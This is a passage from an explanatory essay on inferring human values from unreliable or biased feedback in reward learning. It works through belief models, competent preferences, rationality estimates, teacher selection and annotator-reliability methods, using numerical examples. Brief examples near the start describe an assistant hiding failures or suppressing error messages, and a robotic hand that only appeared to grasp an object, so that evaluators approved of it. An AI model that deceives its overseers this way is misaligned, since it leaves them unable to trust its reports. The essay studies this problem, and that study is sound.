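Now suppose the developer knows about the fifty-fifty belief. The evaluator has also watched some runs in full, and her choices there show that she values stopping after the driver 5 more than failing openly. Her other choices show that she values the quiet log 2 more than failing openly. If x is the value she places on a hidden failure compared with an open one, then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × x = 2, so x is −1. The developer can infer that she considers hidden failures worse than open ones, even though some of her choices seemed to favour them.

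Without the fully watched runs, the equation would have two unknowns. Lang and colleagues work out what remains undetermined, apart from a constant added to every value, and call it the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the values that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever evidence she sees. For instance, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other does not change her choices. Even with a perfect model of her beliefs, a system could therefore infer that she strongly prefers to have errors suppressed.

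Lang and colleagues tested training that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account in four simulated settings. It found the best behaviour in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none, though they attribute one of the three successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. The evaluator was also simulated, and the learning system knew her beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but this holds only where there is no ambiguity.

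People don't have a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, the properties a person cares about. They assume that an item's value is found by multiplying the strength of each feature by how much she likes it, then adding the results. She rates the item using the strengths she believes the features have. Viewers wrongly thought the simulated robotic hand had grasped an object, so their approval would count as approval of grasping.

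In one example, a child called Alice scores four stories. The developer knows which features she finds in each story, but not which features she likes.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If n is her liking for non-linear storytelling and m her liking for moral lessons, story 2 gives n + m = 1 and story 4 gives 3n + 2m = 4. So n is 2 and m is −1. The other two stories then show that her liking for scariness is 1 and her liking for rule-breaking is −2. These four scores are enough to predict her opinion of any other story whose features are known.

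A belief model identifies a person's values if the features of every possible item are linear combinations of the features she believed were in the items she rated. Lang and Forré call such a model complete. It won't be complete if something she cares about never enters her beliefs, unless prior knowledge narrows down her values. For example, if an evaluator rates four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security flaw, her scores would be the same whether she hated security flaws or loved them. Her rating of one more piece of code, with a security flaw she does notice, would show which is true, even though she still misses the first flaw.

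Similarly, the developer can't learn whether the nurse minds outdated law from her ratings of tax answers that rely on the abolished relief, no matter how many she gives. Her rating of a single answer with an error she recognised could be enough, but the developer would have to know which errors she had noticed, and the ratings alone don't show that.

Nobody will know a person's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré propose a weaker requirement, called covering. A substitute model covers the true one if, for any values the person might have, it can reproduce both those values and the ratings she would give. Its features can differ from hers. If the substitute is also complete, any values in it that fit her ratings will assign the right value to every outcome.

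A more flexible model covers more possibilities, but it can also leave more sets of values that fit the evaluator's ratings. Lang and Forré show this with an example of a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator views from below. If the model must assign equal value to mirror-image positions, her ratings identify her values. Without that rule, the model can reward pressing the button in one position and penalise it in the mirror image without changing any rating, because the two look the same from below.

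If no values in a substitute model can reproduce the ratings, the model doesn't cover the true one. But a good fit doesn't prove that it does, because wrong beliefs combined with wrong values can also reproduce the ratings. Lang and Forré suggest building substitutes from the internal features of large AI models, but the proposal is preliminary, their paper is theoretical, and they report no test of it on people.

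### Preferences that predict well

A developer could also give up on describing all of someone's values and trust only the parts that explain her behaviour well. Charlie Steiner calls these parts competent preferences in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum. A preference is competent if modelling the person as an agent who has it predicts her behaviour well across many contexts, relative to the model's complexity. One possible score is the number of bits by which the model shortens a description of her behaviour, minus the number of bits needed to describe the model.

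Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe the preference "the nurse wants the correct answer", and a preference's score is the number of bits it saves in encoding her choices, minus those 50. Encoding 1,000 choices between two answers takes 1,000 bits without a model. On wound care, where she picks the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, the preference saves about 471 bits and scores 421. On tax, where she picks it 55 per cent of the time, it saves about 7 and scores −43. By this measure, a system could rely on her preference for correct answers about wounds but not about tax.

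The approach doesn't require a complete theory of what a person wants. Steiner compares preferences to the ideal gas law, which works well within limits and isn't meant to be fundamental. If a person's answer changes with the wording of the question or the order of the arguments, the score correctly drops.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that weighing fit against simplicity can favour absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Steiner rules many of these out by considering only models in which the person is an agent with recognisably human limitations. That restriction is a normative assumption, and he admits he doesn't know how to define it precisely.

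A bias can also be highly predictive. If the nurse picks the firmer tax answer 80 per cent of the time, a preference for firmness saves about 278 bits over 1,000 choices and becomes her most competent preference about tax. Steiner responds that people also have preferences about how others should interpret them. They regard some of their own habits as bias or addiction, for example, and the nurse might not want her taste for firmness to count. A system would have to infer those preferences too, which raises the same problem.

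The difficulty is greatest where the person can't evaluate the output at all. She has no competent preference against a subtly wrong answer, yet something has clearly gone wrong if she gets one. A low score also doesn't mean that she cares little about the matter. In the closing essay, *Goodhart*, Steiner accepts that it is hard to capture what is bad about some behaviour using competent preferences. He also rejects the idea that a person has one true set of values to be found. He leaves several problems open, including how to find agent-like models of people inside a larger model of the world. The approach is still a way of thinking about values rather than a tested method.

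### Learning the errors from data

A system might learn people's biases instead of having them specified in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly. Others were tempted by nearby rewards, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version.

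A neural network learned how these simulated people planned, and the researchers inferred from the people's behaviour which rewards they were seeking. They scored the result by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

The researchers first had to assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. That wasn't enough, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, it was given none, but the researchers assumed people were close to optimal. They therefore trained the network to imitate perfect planners before it adapted to the biased ones.

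| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume noisily rational planning | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. The network without the near-optimal start was the better predictor, getting 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves right on new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the network with it. Yet the values it inferred were almost worthless. This is also a reason for caution about competent preferences, since a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person wants.

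Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either fixed kind of planning. But the network planned inaccurately, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. For people who planned perfectly, an exact model of perfect planning recovered values worth 98 per cent of the maximum, compared with about 87 per cent for the network. Today's better networks could close that gap, but the method would still need a starting assumption.

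The assumption that people plan the same way everywhere is especially doubtful for unfamiliar situations. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The nurse makes mistakes on wound questions because she is tired, but on tax questions she judges answers by their tone. A system that learned her errors from the wound questions would misinterpret her feedback on the tax questions.

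A known bias, though, can make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares how a rational person and an optimist act near a hole. The rational person keeps away from the hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her path doesn't reveal her preference. The optimist risks falling in and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell which reward that is.

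The rational person avoids the hole no matter which of the two rewards she prefers, so her path doesn't reveal her preference. The optimist risks the hole to reach the reward she values more, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference from her path.

### What familiarity and deliberation would assume

Using familiarity still requires the near-optimal assumption, that people choose close to what they want, but only on subjects they know. To draw conclusions about the nurse's tax choices, we must also assume that she wants the same things from a tax answer as from a wound answer. Suppose that on wounds she picks a hesitant correct answer over a firm wrong one. Her preference for firm tax answers then looks like a mistake, because she doesn't choose that way when she can tell which answer is correct.

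Both assumptions could be false. If an accountant did no better than the nurse on tax, knowledge of the subject would be a poor guide to reliability. If the nurse had spent thirty years using an outdated dressing, her choices about it would be consistent but wrong, despite her familiarity with it. A developer could test the second assumption by teaching her the relevant tax rule and repeating the comparison. If she still picked the firm answer while knowing it was wrong, her choice would look more like a preference for firmness.

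These tests also require assumptions. Comparing her judgments with known answers shows that she is mistaken about the law. To conclude that she also chose against her own wishes, we must assume that she wanted the law stated correctly.

A developer who uses deliberation to tell mistakes from preferences assumes that when a person's snap and considered judgements conflict, the considered one is closer to what she wants. Her behaviour alone can't show whether this is true, because it includes both judgements. Evidence can still make the assumption less plausible, for example if her considered judgements are less accurate on questions with known answers, or depend on which argument she hears first. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which some people reversed their view on a puzzle about rational choice after hearing arguments for one answer. If equally good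 arguments for the other answer would have changed their minds back, their final view depended on which arguments they heard last, and a developer would have little reason to prefer it to their first.

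## Can familiarity show which feedback to trust?

If people choose well on subjects they know, a developer can give a nurse's picks on wound care much more weight than her picks on tax when training the reward model. This works when her tax errors are random, but works badly when other laypeople make the same errors. The weighting also can't teach the reward model what a good tax answer looks like.

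### From familiarity to β

The developer estimates how well the judge knows this kind of case, converts the estimate into a β, and uses that β in the choice formula when fitting the reward model to her pick.

The developer can estimate β by testing the nurse on 100 comparisons with known answers in each subject. She gets 88 right on wound care and 55 on tax. If the right answer is better by 1 in every pair, β is the natural logarithm of the ratio of her right picks to her wrong ones. That gives ln(88/12), or about 2, for wound care, and ln(55/45), or about 0.2, for tax. The developer has to assume the size of the gap in quality because the nurse's picks determine only the product of β and the gap. When the nurse later compares two answers about a pressure sore, the developer uses β = 2.

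With only a hundred questions, luck could easily move her score by ten points in either direction. A score of 55 is therefore consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 45 to 65 per cent, and a β from −0.2 to 0.6, so we can't tell from this test whether her tax picks are slightly useful or useless. "Tax" is also a broad subject. She files her own return, so she probably knows more about ordinary deductions than about inherited houses, but testing each separately would take hundreds more questions.

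### What β does during training

Let Δr be the reward model's score for the answer the nurse picked minus its score for the other one. By the choice formula, her pick has probability σ(βΔr), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. Fitting maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and the gradient of one pick's logarithm is:

β(1 − σ(βΔr))∇Δr

∇Δr is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to widen the gap, and the number in front of it determines how far the pick moves them. The part in brackets is the probability the model assigned to the answer she rejected, so a pick to which the model had already assigned a high probability has little effect.

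If both answers have the same score before training, the difference between their scores is 0, and σ(0) = 0.5. A wound pick then pushes with strength 2 × 0.5 = 1 and a tax pick with strength 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is the tenfold difference the developer wanted.

But β also appears inside σ, so it does more than weight the picks. Once the gap has grown to 2, a wound pick pushes with strength 0.04 and a tax pick with 0.08. This is because a gap of 2 already explains nearly every pick by a reliable judge, while an unreliable judge's picks are still hard to predict.

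This affects the gap the model settles on after many picks. Suppose one tax answer is better than the other by 1. The nurse picks the better answer 55 per cent of the time if her errors are random, but only 47.5 per cent of the time if the worse answer has the firm tone she likes.

| How the developer fits her tax picks | Fitted gap, random errors | Fitted gap, bias towards firmness |
|---|---|---|
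| β = 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| β = 1, with each pick counting a tenth as much | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| β = 0.2 | 1 | −0.5 |

If the errors are random, the correct β recovers the true gap of 1, which ordinary training shrinks to 0.2. If they come from a bias, the same β makes the wrong gap five times as large as ordinary training would. Giving each pick less weight doesn't change the fitted gap in either case, but it gives other data more influence on any parameters that wound and tax answers share. A developer who suspects bias may therefore do better with a small weight than with a small β.

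### When ten weak judgements equal a strong one

Ten independent tax picks for A count as much as one wound pick for A, because exp(0.2) to the tenth power is exp(2). If A is equally likely beforehand to be better or worse than B by 1, ten tax picks or one wound pick will raise the probability that A is better to 0.88. A single tax pick will raise it only to 0.55.

In practice, reaching a lead of ten picks over B takes many more than ten answers, because each pick for B reduces the lead. If each person picks the better answer 55 per cent of the time, the lead grows by about one for every ten people asked, so a lead of ten takes about 100 answers on average.

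The sum is also valid only if people's errors are independent. Suppose ten laypeople all choose whichever tax answer is firmer, and the firmer answer is correct 55 per cent of the time. Each would score 55 per cent on a test, so each gets a β of 0.2. When all ten pick A, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that A is better. But we learn only that A is firmer, so the true probability is 0.55, and asking another thousand people like them wouldn't change it.

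A bias towards the wrong answer is worse, because a low β only delays the wrong conclusion. If people pick the better answer 47.5 per cent of the time, 1,000 of them will give the worse answer a lead of about 50. At β = 0.2, the odds are then more than 20,000 to one in favour of the worse answer.

Developers can check for this problem using the same test questions they use to estimate β. If people tend to fail the same questions, their answers are not independent, and ten answers should count for less than the formula implies.

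### Choosing whom to ask

A developer with access to several judges can also use β to decide who should answer each question. This is hard because an answer's reliability depends on both the person and the question, and the learning system can't observe expertise directly. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) gave an early formal account of this difficulty. In its model, β depends on the two things being compared, so the same person can have a high β on one comparison and a low β on another.

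They simulated four teachers, each reliable on a different part of the task, and used the teachers' feedback to train systems to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged figure walk.

| Who answered each question | Average score, pole | Average score, walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 | 259 |
| The teacher with the highest β | 756 | 890 |

The improvement in walking is clear. The pole results are less certain because there were only five runs and the scores varied widely. Daniels-Koch and Freedman also gave the system every teacher's β, so the experiment shows how much knowing people's expertise would help, but not how to estimate it. Their early attempts suggested that estimating it would be difficult. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Czempin and colleagues have since learned a reward model together with a β that varies by case. They assumed that no annotator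 was systematically wrong, and they used a set of trusted examples to select the final model.

Experts usually cost more, so the most reliable person isn't always the best one to ask. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), a system decides at each step whether to act on what it has learned or pay for an answer from a teacher it chooses. In the main simulation, the system recommends conferences to a student and can ask any of three simulated professors which type of paper is more relevant to her. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50.

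The system that chose its own teacher earned more over 1,000 steps than systems that asked on a fixed schedule, and learned the relevance of each type of paper more accurately. A version that could decide when to ask but got a random professor usually failed to find the best conference. The comparison with fixed schedules somewhat favours the new method, because those systems always asked the professor with a β of 0.01. If one type of paper is better by 6, that professor picks it only about 51.5 per cent of the time.

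The same approach applies to other sources of unreliable information. In a second simulation, COVID-19 tests took the place of teachers, with costs based on real prices, from $1.20 for a symptom survey to $62 for a laboratory test. A method that vaccinated patients at random and never tested them earned slightly more reward than active selection, but it never learned which vaccine worked best.

Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β from people's answers. If the nurse picks the better of two tax answers 55 per cent of the time and an accountant picks it 88 per cent of the time, the accountant's β is about ten times the nurse's. This ratio doesn't depend on how much better one answer is, as long as both people assign the same values to the answers. But the method can't compare one person's β across subjects, such as the nurse's on tax and on wounds, because that would need a single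 comparison that belonged to both subjects.

In a test on two simulated teachers whose true values were 0.01 and 1, the estimate had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to identify the better teacher, but not to tell how bad the worse one is. Real people would be harder to test this way, because someone who sees the same comparison many times will probably remember their earlier answer.

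### Why a less reliable judge can be more informative

The person with the highest β isn't always the best one to ask, even when everyone costs the same. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) that a less rational teacher can be more informative, because her mistakes reveal how close the options are in value.

Suppose we already know that A is better than B and want to know whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A perfectly reliable judge picks A in both cases, so her answer doesn't help. A judge with β = 1 picks A 62 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2. If she picks B, the odds that the gap is 0.5 rather than 2 rise by a factor of about 3.2.

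Barnett and colleagues tested this on a simulated system that learned to recommend restaurants, which differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. The system could ask any of 21 simulated teachers with β values from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, it did better when it chose the teacher whose answer should most reduce the expected error than when it always asked the most rational teacher. Early in training, the best teachers had a high β, because the system still had to learn which restaurants were better. Later, less rational teachers helped it learn how much better those restaurants were.

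The system knew every teacher's β in advance, and the teachers made mistakes exactly as the choice formula predicts, more often when the options were close. A person judging an unfamiliar subject may not make mistakes in that pattern. If the nurse can't see the error in a tax answer, she may miss one that costs thousands as easily as one that costs pennies. Her mistakes would then provide no information about how much better one answer is than the other. The finding supports asking a slightly inconsistent accountant to compare two answers of similar quality, but it gives little reason to ask someone who doesn't know tax.

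### Cheaper signs of reliability

Developers rarely have test scores for every person on every subject, so they may look for other signs that a judgement is unreliable. Whether these signs help depends on whether the judge can tell that she knows too little about the subject. The nurse knows that some tax questions baffle her, but she feels sure about others because she hasn't heard that the legislature abolished the relief.

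| Sign | When a question baffles her | When she hasn't heard about the abolished relief |
|---|---|---|
| Known expertise | Suggests low trust | Suggests low trust |
| Agreement with other laypeople | Low, if they are guessing too | High, because they make the same mistake |
| Stated confidence | Low, if she is honest about it | High |
| Response time | Long if she struggles, short if she gives up | Probably normal |
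| A model's estimate of difficulty or bias | Useful if the model can tell what is hard for her | Useful only if the model knows about the change |

Known expertise is the only sign that reliably gives a warning in both cases. The other signs are easier to obtain, but they tend not to reveal mistakes that nobody involved has noticed.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train a language model on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons in which annotators also recorded how confident they were. Removing the comparisons annotators were least confident about raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, from 43.7 to 45.2 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality, the win rate rose slightly after correction for answer length and fell slightly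 without it. Stated confidence therefore seems somewhat useful for deciding which comparisons to keep, but the benefit was small and they tested only one model.

Response time is harder to interpret. The nurse may answer slowly because she is thinking carefully or because she is confused, and quickly because she knows the subject or because she only glanced at the tone. Response time might be more useful if a developer compared it with her usual speed on questions she knows well.

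*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how closely a person's feedback should match her true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, this produced reward models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the signals behind this approach as clicks, time spent and a model's prediction of difficulty. Reliability-aware preference learning (RAPL), published in 2025, also estimates how reliable each judgement is and weights the reward model's training accordingly.

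A model has to predict which questions are difficult for the person judging. A question about home-office expenses may be easy for a model and one about the deckhand's dressing hard, but the nurse finds the expenses hard and the dressing easy. A developer who lowered β whenever a question was hard for the model would give too little weight to some of the nurse's best feedback.

### Inferring reliability from disagreement

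If several people judge the same comparisons, a developer can estimate their reliability without knowing any correct answers. The standard method goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and scores each person by how often their judgments match it. It then guesses the answers again, giving more weight to people with high scores, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

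Huang and colleagues applied this to real human feedback. For each annotator, their method estimates how often she chooses A, B or a tie when each is the true preference, then averages her three accuracy rates into one reliability score. It uses these scores to infer the preferred answer in each comparison and drops those it classifies as ties. It then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

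On MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons labelled by 227 people, this raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. Removing the least confident labels instead gave 45.2 per cent. Results with other models and training methods were mostly positive but less consistent. With a stronger starting model, the same method lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from identifying which answer was better and which comparisons to drop. The share of comparisons classed as ties rose from 12 to 29 per cent. When Huang and colleagues kept this step but removed the weighting, the win rate was still 45.4 per cent. When they kept the weighting but went back to simple voting, the win rate fell to 42.5 per cent, below ordinary training. The weighting was also mild. If annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous comparison gets a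 weight of about 0.88 and a three-to-two split about 0.51.

Their largest gain came on another dataset, HelpSteer2, where one training method had lowered the model's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9 to 6.1 per cent. Accounting for reliability raised the result to 26.1 per cent, still below the model's score before training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues grouped labels by their position in the data and treated each of the six positions as a person. The improvement suggests that the positions differ in some useful way, but we can learn little from it about individual people's reliability.

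The scores also need plenty of data. Most annotators with very low scores on MultiPref had labelled only a few comparisons, so their scores may have been low by chance. Each person gets a single score across all subjects. The nurse could instead get separate scores for wound care and tax, but each would be based on even fewer labels.

Many datasets have only one label for each comparison, so there is no vote to start from. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead weighs each label against the prediction of the model being trained. Suppose the nurse picks B, her estimated reliability is 0.7, and the model currently gives B a probability of 0.2 of being better. The probability that her label is correct is then 0.2 × 0.7 divided by (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.37. Training then raises the model's probability for B from 0.2 towards 0.37, rather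 than towards 1 as it would if her label were treated as certain. Because 0.37 is below 0.7, the label also lowers her estimated reliability.

Cao and colleagues report win-rate gains of up to 7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. They also prove that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. A model trained on flawed labels won't meet that condition, and its errors could make accurate annotators look unreliable.

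A shared bias can mislead all these methods. Suppose the nurse, a teacher and an accountant each judge 100 tax comparisons. The nurse and the teacher always choose the firmer answer, which is correct 55 times. The accountant is correct 88 times, regardless of tone. Since the nurse and the teacher always agree, the method treats their choices as correct and scores them both at 100 per cent. The accountant matches them only about 54 times, so she seems to be guessing, and the method gives her the least weight even though she is the one who knows tax.

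*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* presents a method that learns a trust value for each judge, even if no two judges label the same comparison. In simulations, its success depended on whether most judges were reliable. With three reliable judges and one whose preferences were reversed, it learned the right values in all 200 runs, but with one reliable judge and three reversed ones, it learned them in none. With ten judges, it succeeded about 99 per cent of the time when reliable judges outnumbered reversed ones, and failed when reversed judges were the majority.

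Those reversed judges were consistently wrong, so their answers were easy to use once the method had identified them. When a simulated judge reversed her preferences only some of the time, the method gave her answers less weight instead of flipping them. It would probably do the same with the nurse, because she is often right about wounds and sometimes systematically wrong about tax.

People may also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with reliability. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree legitimately, but their method treats those differences as noise around a collective preference. If most people would accept the risk of an audit to save money and the nurse wouldn't, the method could mark her as unreliable because her preference is different. Her ignorance of tax law is also no reason to ignore what she says about how much risk she wants to take. Freedman and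 colleagues warn that estimates of β could also track seniority, education or cultural background, so a system might consult some groups less often.

### Estimating bias in a single judgement

Horter and colleagues estimate the reliability of each choice rather than each person. They ask a language model how likely it is that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and convert its answer into β with this formula:

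β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is the estimated chance of bias, θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k determines how sharply β falls around that point. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, β is about 0.98 for a choice with D = 0.1 and about 0.02 for one with D = 0.9.

D depends on the person's choice as well as on the question. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. Someone who chooses the first has avoided the bias, so that answer keeps a high β. A method that distrusted every answer to the question would discount the correct ones too. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't discount an accountant's choice just because most people find the question hard.

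The researchers simulated the biased labels in their experiments. Each comparison came from a test of cognitive biases and paired a correct answer with a biased one. In the main experiment, the labels favored the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and measured how often the language model answered new questions correctly.

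| Training on the larger dataset | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Same β for every label | about 1.7% |
| β based on the estimated chance of bias | 67.6% |

Changing the constant from 1 to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 made almost no difference, because three biased labels still outweighed one correct label. With the values of k and θ above and equal starting scores, a correct label at D = 0.1 pushes with strength 0.49, while three biased labels at D = 0.9 push the other way with a combined strength of 0.03.

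On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the method did much better than training with a constant β, but its improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant on the 21 test questions. A model trained on this dataset did get better at avoiding anchoring, a bias found in both datasets, when tested on the larger one. Its accuracy was 44.3 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for the untrained model.

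The method needs some correct answers. Horter and colleagues used labelled examples to choose k and θ. On the larger dataset, they also used 20 examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judging model's verdicts were systematically backwards, and they reversed its verdicts on those biases.

### What a low weight leaves out

If the developer gives the nurse's tax picks a β of zero, their gradient is zero and the reward model learns nothing from them, true or false. It will still score every tax answer based on whatever it learned elsewhere, and the assistant will still train on those scores. For instance, if good answers about wounds tend to recommend seeing a professional, the reward model may reward a tax answer for the same advice, however bad the rest of the answer is.

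Horter and colleagues' results show how much the method depends on having some correct labels. When half the labels were correct, the trained model answered 82.7 per cent of questions correctly. This fell to 67.6 per cent when a quarter were correct, and to 53.5 per cent when a sixth were. They didn't test a dataset with no correct labels, but reducing the weight of wrong labels couldn't reveal the right answers in such a dataset.

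The judging model also supplied much of the information, because the data contained labels for both the correct and the biased answer, and the model's estimates largely determined which labels counted. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias where the judging model identified the biased answer more than 85 per cent of the time. It rose by at most one point on the four types where the model did so less than 55 per cent of the time.

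Horter and colleagues argue that a model may be better at recognising a bias than avoiding it, which would make such a judge useful even when its own answers are poor. That is plausible for well-studied errors such as the one about Linda. But the model can recognise that the nurse has relied on an abolished relief only if it knows that the legislature abolished it, and then it could correct the tax answer directly. Without that knowledge, it would probably give her pick a high β.

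Asking a different person helps only if someone suitable is available. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulations, some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise, so even the best teacher had a low β. The researchers tried to avoid these comparisons by asking about pairs of similar behaviours. This raised the average score for walking from 890 to 950 but lowered the score for the pole from 756 to 580, possibly because very similar pairs taught the system little. Avoiding hard comparisons also leaves the system without feedback on cases that users may still ask about.

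For tax questions, the developer could pay an accountant. If β is 2 for the accountant and 0.2 for the nurse, and the gap is 1, the accountant's answer provides about 76 times as much evidence on average, so it could be worth a much higher price. If no accountant is available, the developer could give the nurse the relevant law and enough time to read it, and see whether she changes her mind.

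## What does it show when people reverse a judgement after deliberation?

If a nurse judging tax answers often reverses her snap judgements on one kind of question after reading the relevant law, her other snap judgements on that kind of question are probably unreliable too. A developer could train a model to spot them. Reversals also suggest which answer the reward model should prefer, which giving her snap judgements a low weight can't do.

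Treating a reversal after deliberation as a correction works only if people's considered judgements are better than their snap judgements. There is some evidence that they are on questions with checkable answers, but much less on moral questions, where people also change their answers for no apparent reason.

### From reversals to training data

The developer asks the nurse for both a snap judgement and a considered judgement of the same items. The developer then trains a model to predict whether she will reverse her snap judgement, given the question, the two answers and the snap judgement itself. The model can then estimate the chance of a reversal for every item she has judged only quickly.

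Psychologists collect similar pairs of answers using a "two-response paradigm". *The Temporal Dynamics of Third-Party Moral Judgment of Harm Transgressions* (Schwartz, Djeriouat and Trémolière, 2023) used this method to study how harshly people judge someone who has caused harm. How harshly people judged depended on how much time and mental capacity they had when they answered.

Researchers predict considered judgements instead of collecting them to save time. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the research organisation Ought's account of its work on this problem, gives five hours as a possible time for one considered judgement. At that rate, 1,000 of them would take 5,000 hours. Collecting considered judgements of only 100 items, and 30-second snap judgements of all 1,000, would take about 508 hours.

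Suppose the model learns that the nurse tends to reverse when she has picked a firm answer that relies on a tax relief, and it predicts a 73 per cent chance of reversal for one such pick. If her considered judgement would be right, her snap pick has only a 27 per cent chance of being right. With a gap of 1 between the answers, that means a β of ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, so her pick counts as evidence for the answer she rejected. Her shared preference for firm answers then no longer misleads the reward model, provided that reading the law actually removes that preference.

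### Predicting what people will conclude

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, used data from more than 800 people to try to predict the probability a person would give after deliberating. They did not predict whether the person would reverse, but the two are closely related, since a reversal is a move from one side of 50 per cent to the other.

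The researchers designed two tasks. In the estimation task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In a stranger example, they judged whether 15 million was more than the population of Moscow multiplied by the smaller angle, in degrees, between the hands of a clock at 1:45. This looks hard until one notices that Moscow has over ten million people and the angle is much more than two degrees. In the fact-checking task, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. The researchers took professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers.

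| | Estimation | Political fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Outside help | None | Online research |
| Time for the snap judgement | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Further time for an intermediate judgement | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Further time for the considered judgement | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgements, all stages | 18,577 | 7,974 |

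At each stage, people could change the probability they had given, or move on early. Most were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. In a pilot, the researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk instead, but struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded effort without encouraging people to look up the answers.

Several of the prediction methods came from collaborative filtering, which is used to recommend films to people based on the ratings of others with similar tastes. Evans and colleagues tested two standard versions, nearest neighbours and singular value decomposition, and two that used neural networks. They also tested a Bayesian regression that pooled everyone's judgements of a question and tracked how they changed with time. It did not use information about who had answered or what the question said.

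The researchers scored each method by its mean squared error, where lower is better. For example, if a method predicts 0.5 and the person says 0.9, the squared error is 0.16. To imitate a developer who can collect only a few considered judgements, they also trained each method on data that kept these judgements for only 3 per cent of the pairs of person and question.

| Method | Fact-checking, all data | Fact-checking, few considered judgements | Estimation, all data | Estimation, few considered judgements |
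|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural network, steady change over time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
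| Know the truth, predict people's average response | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

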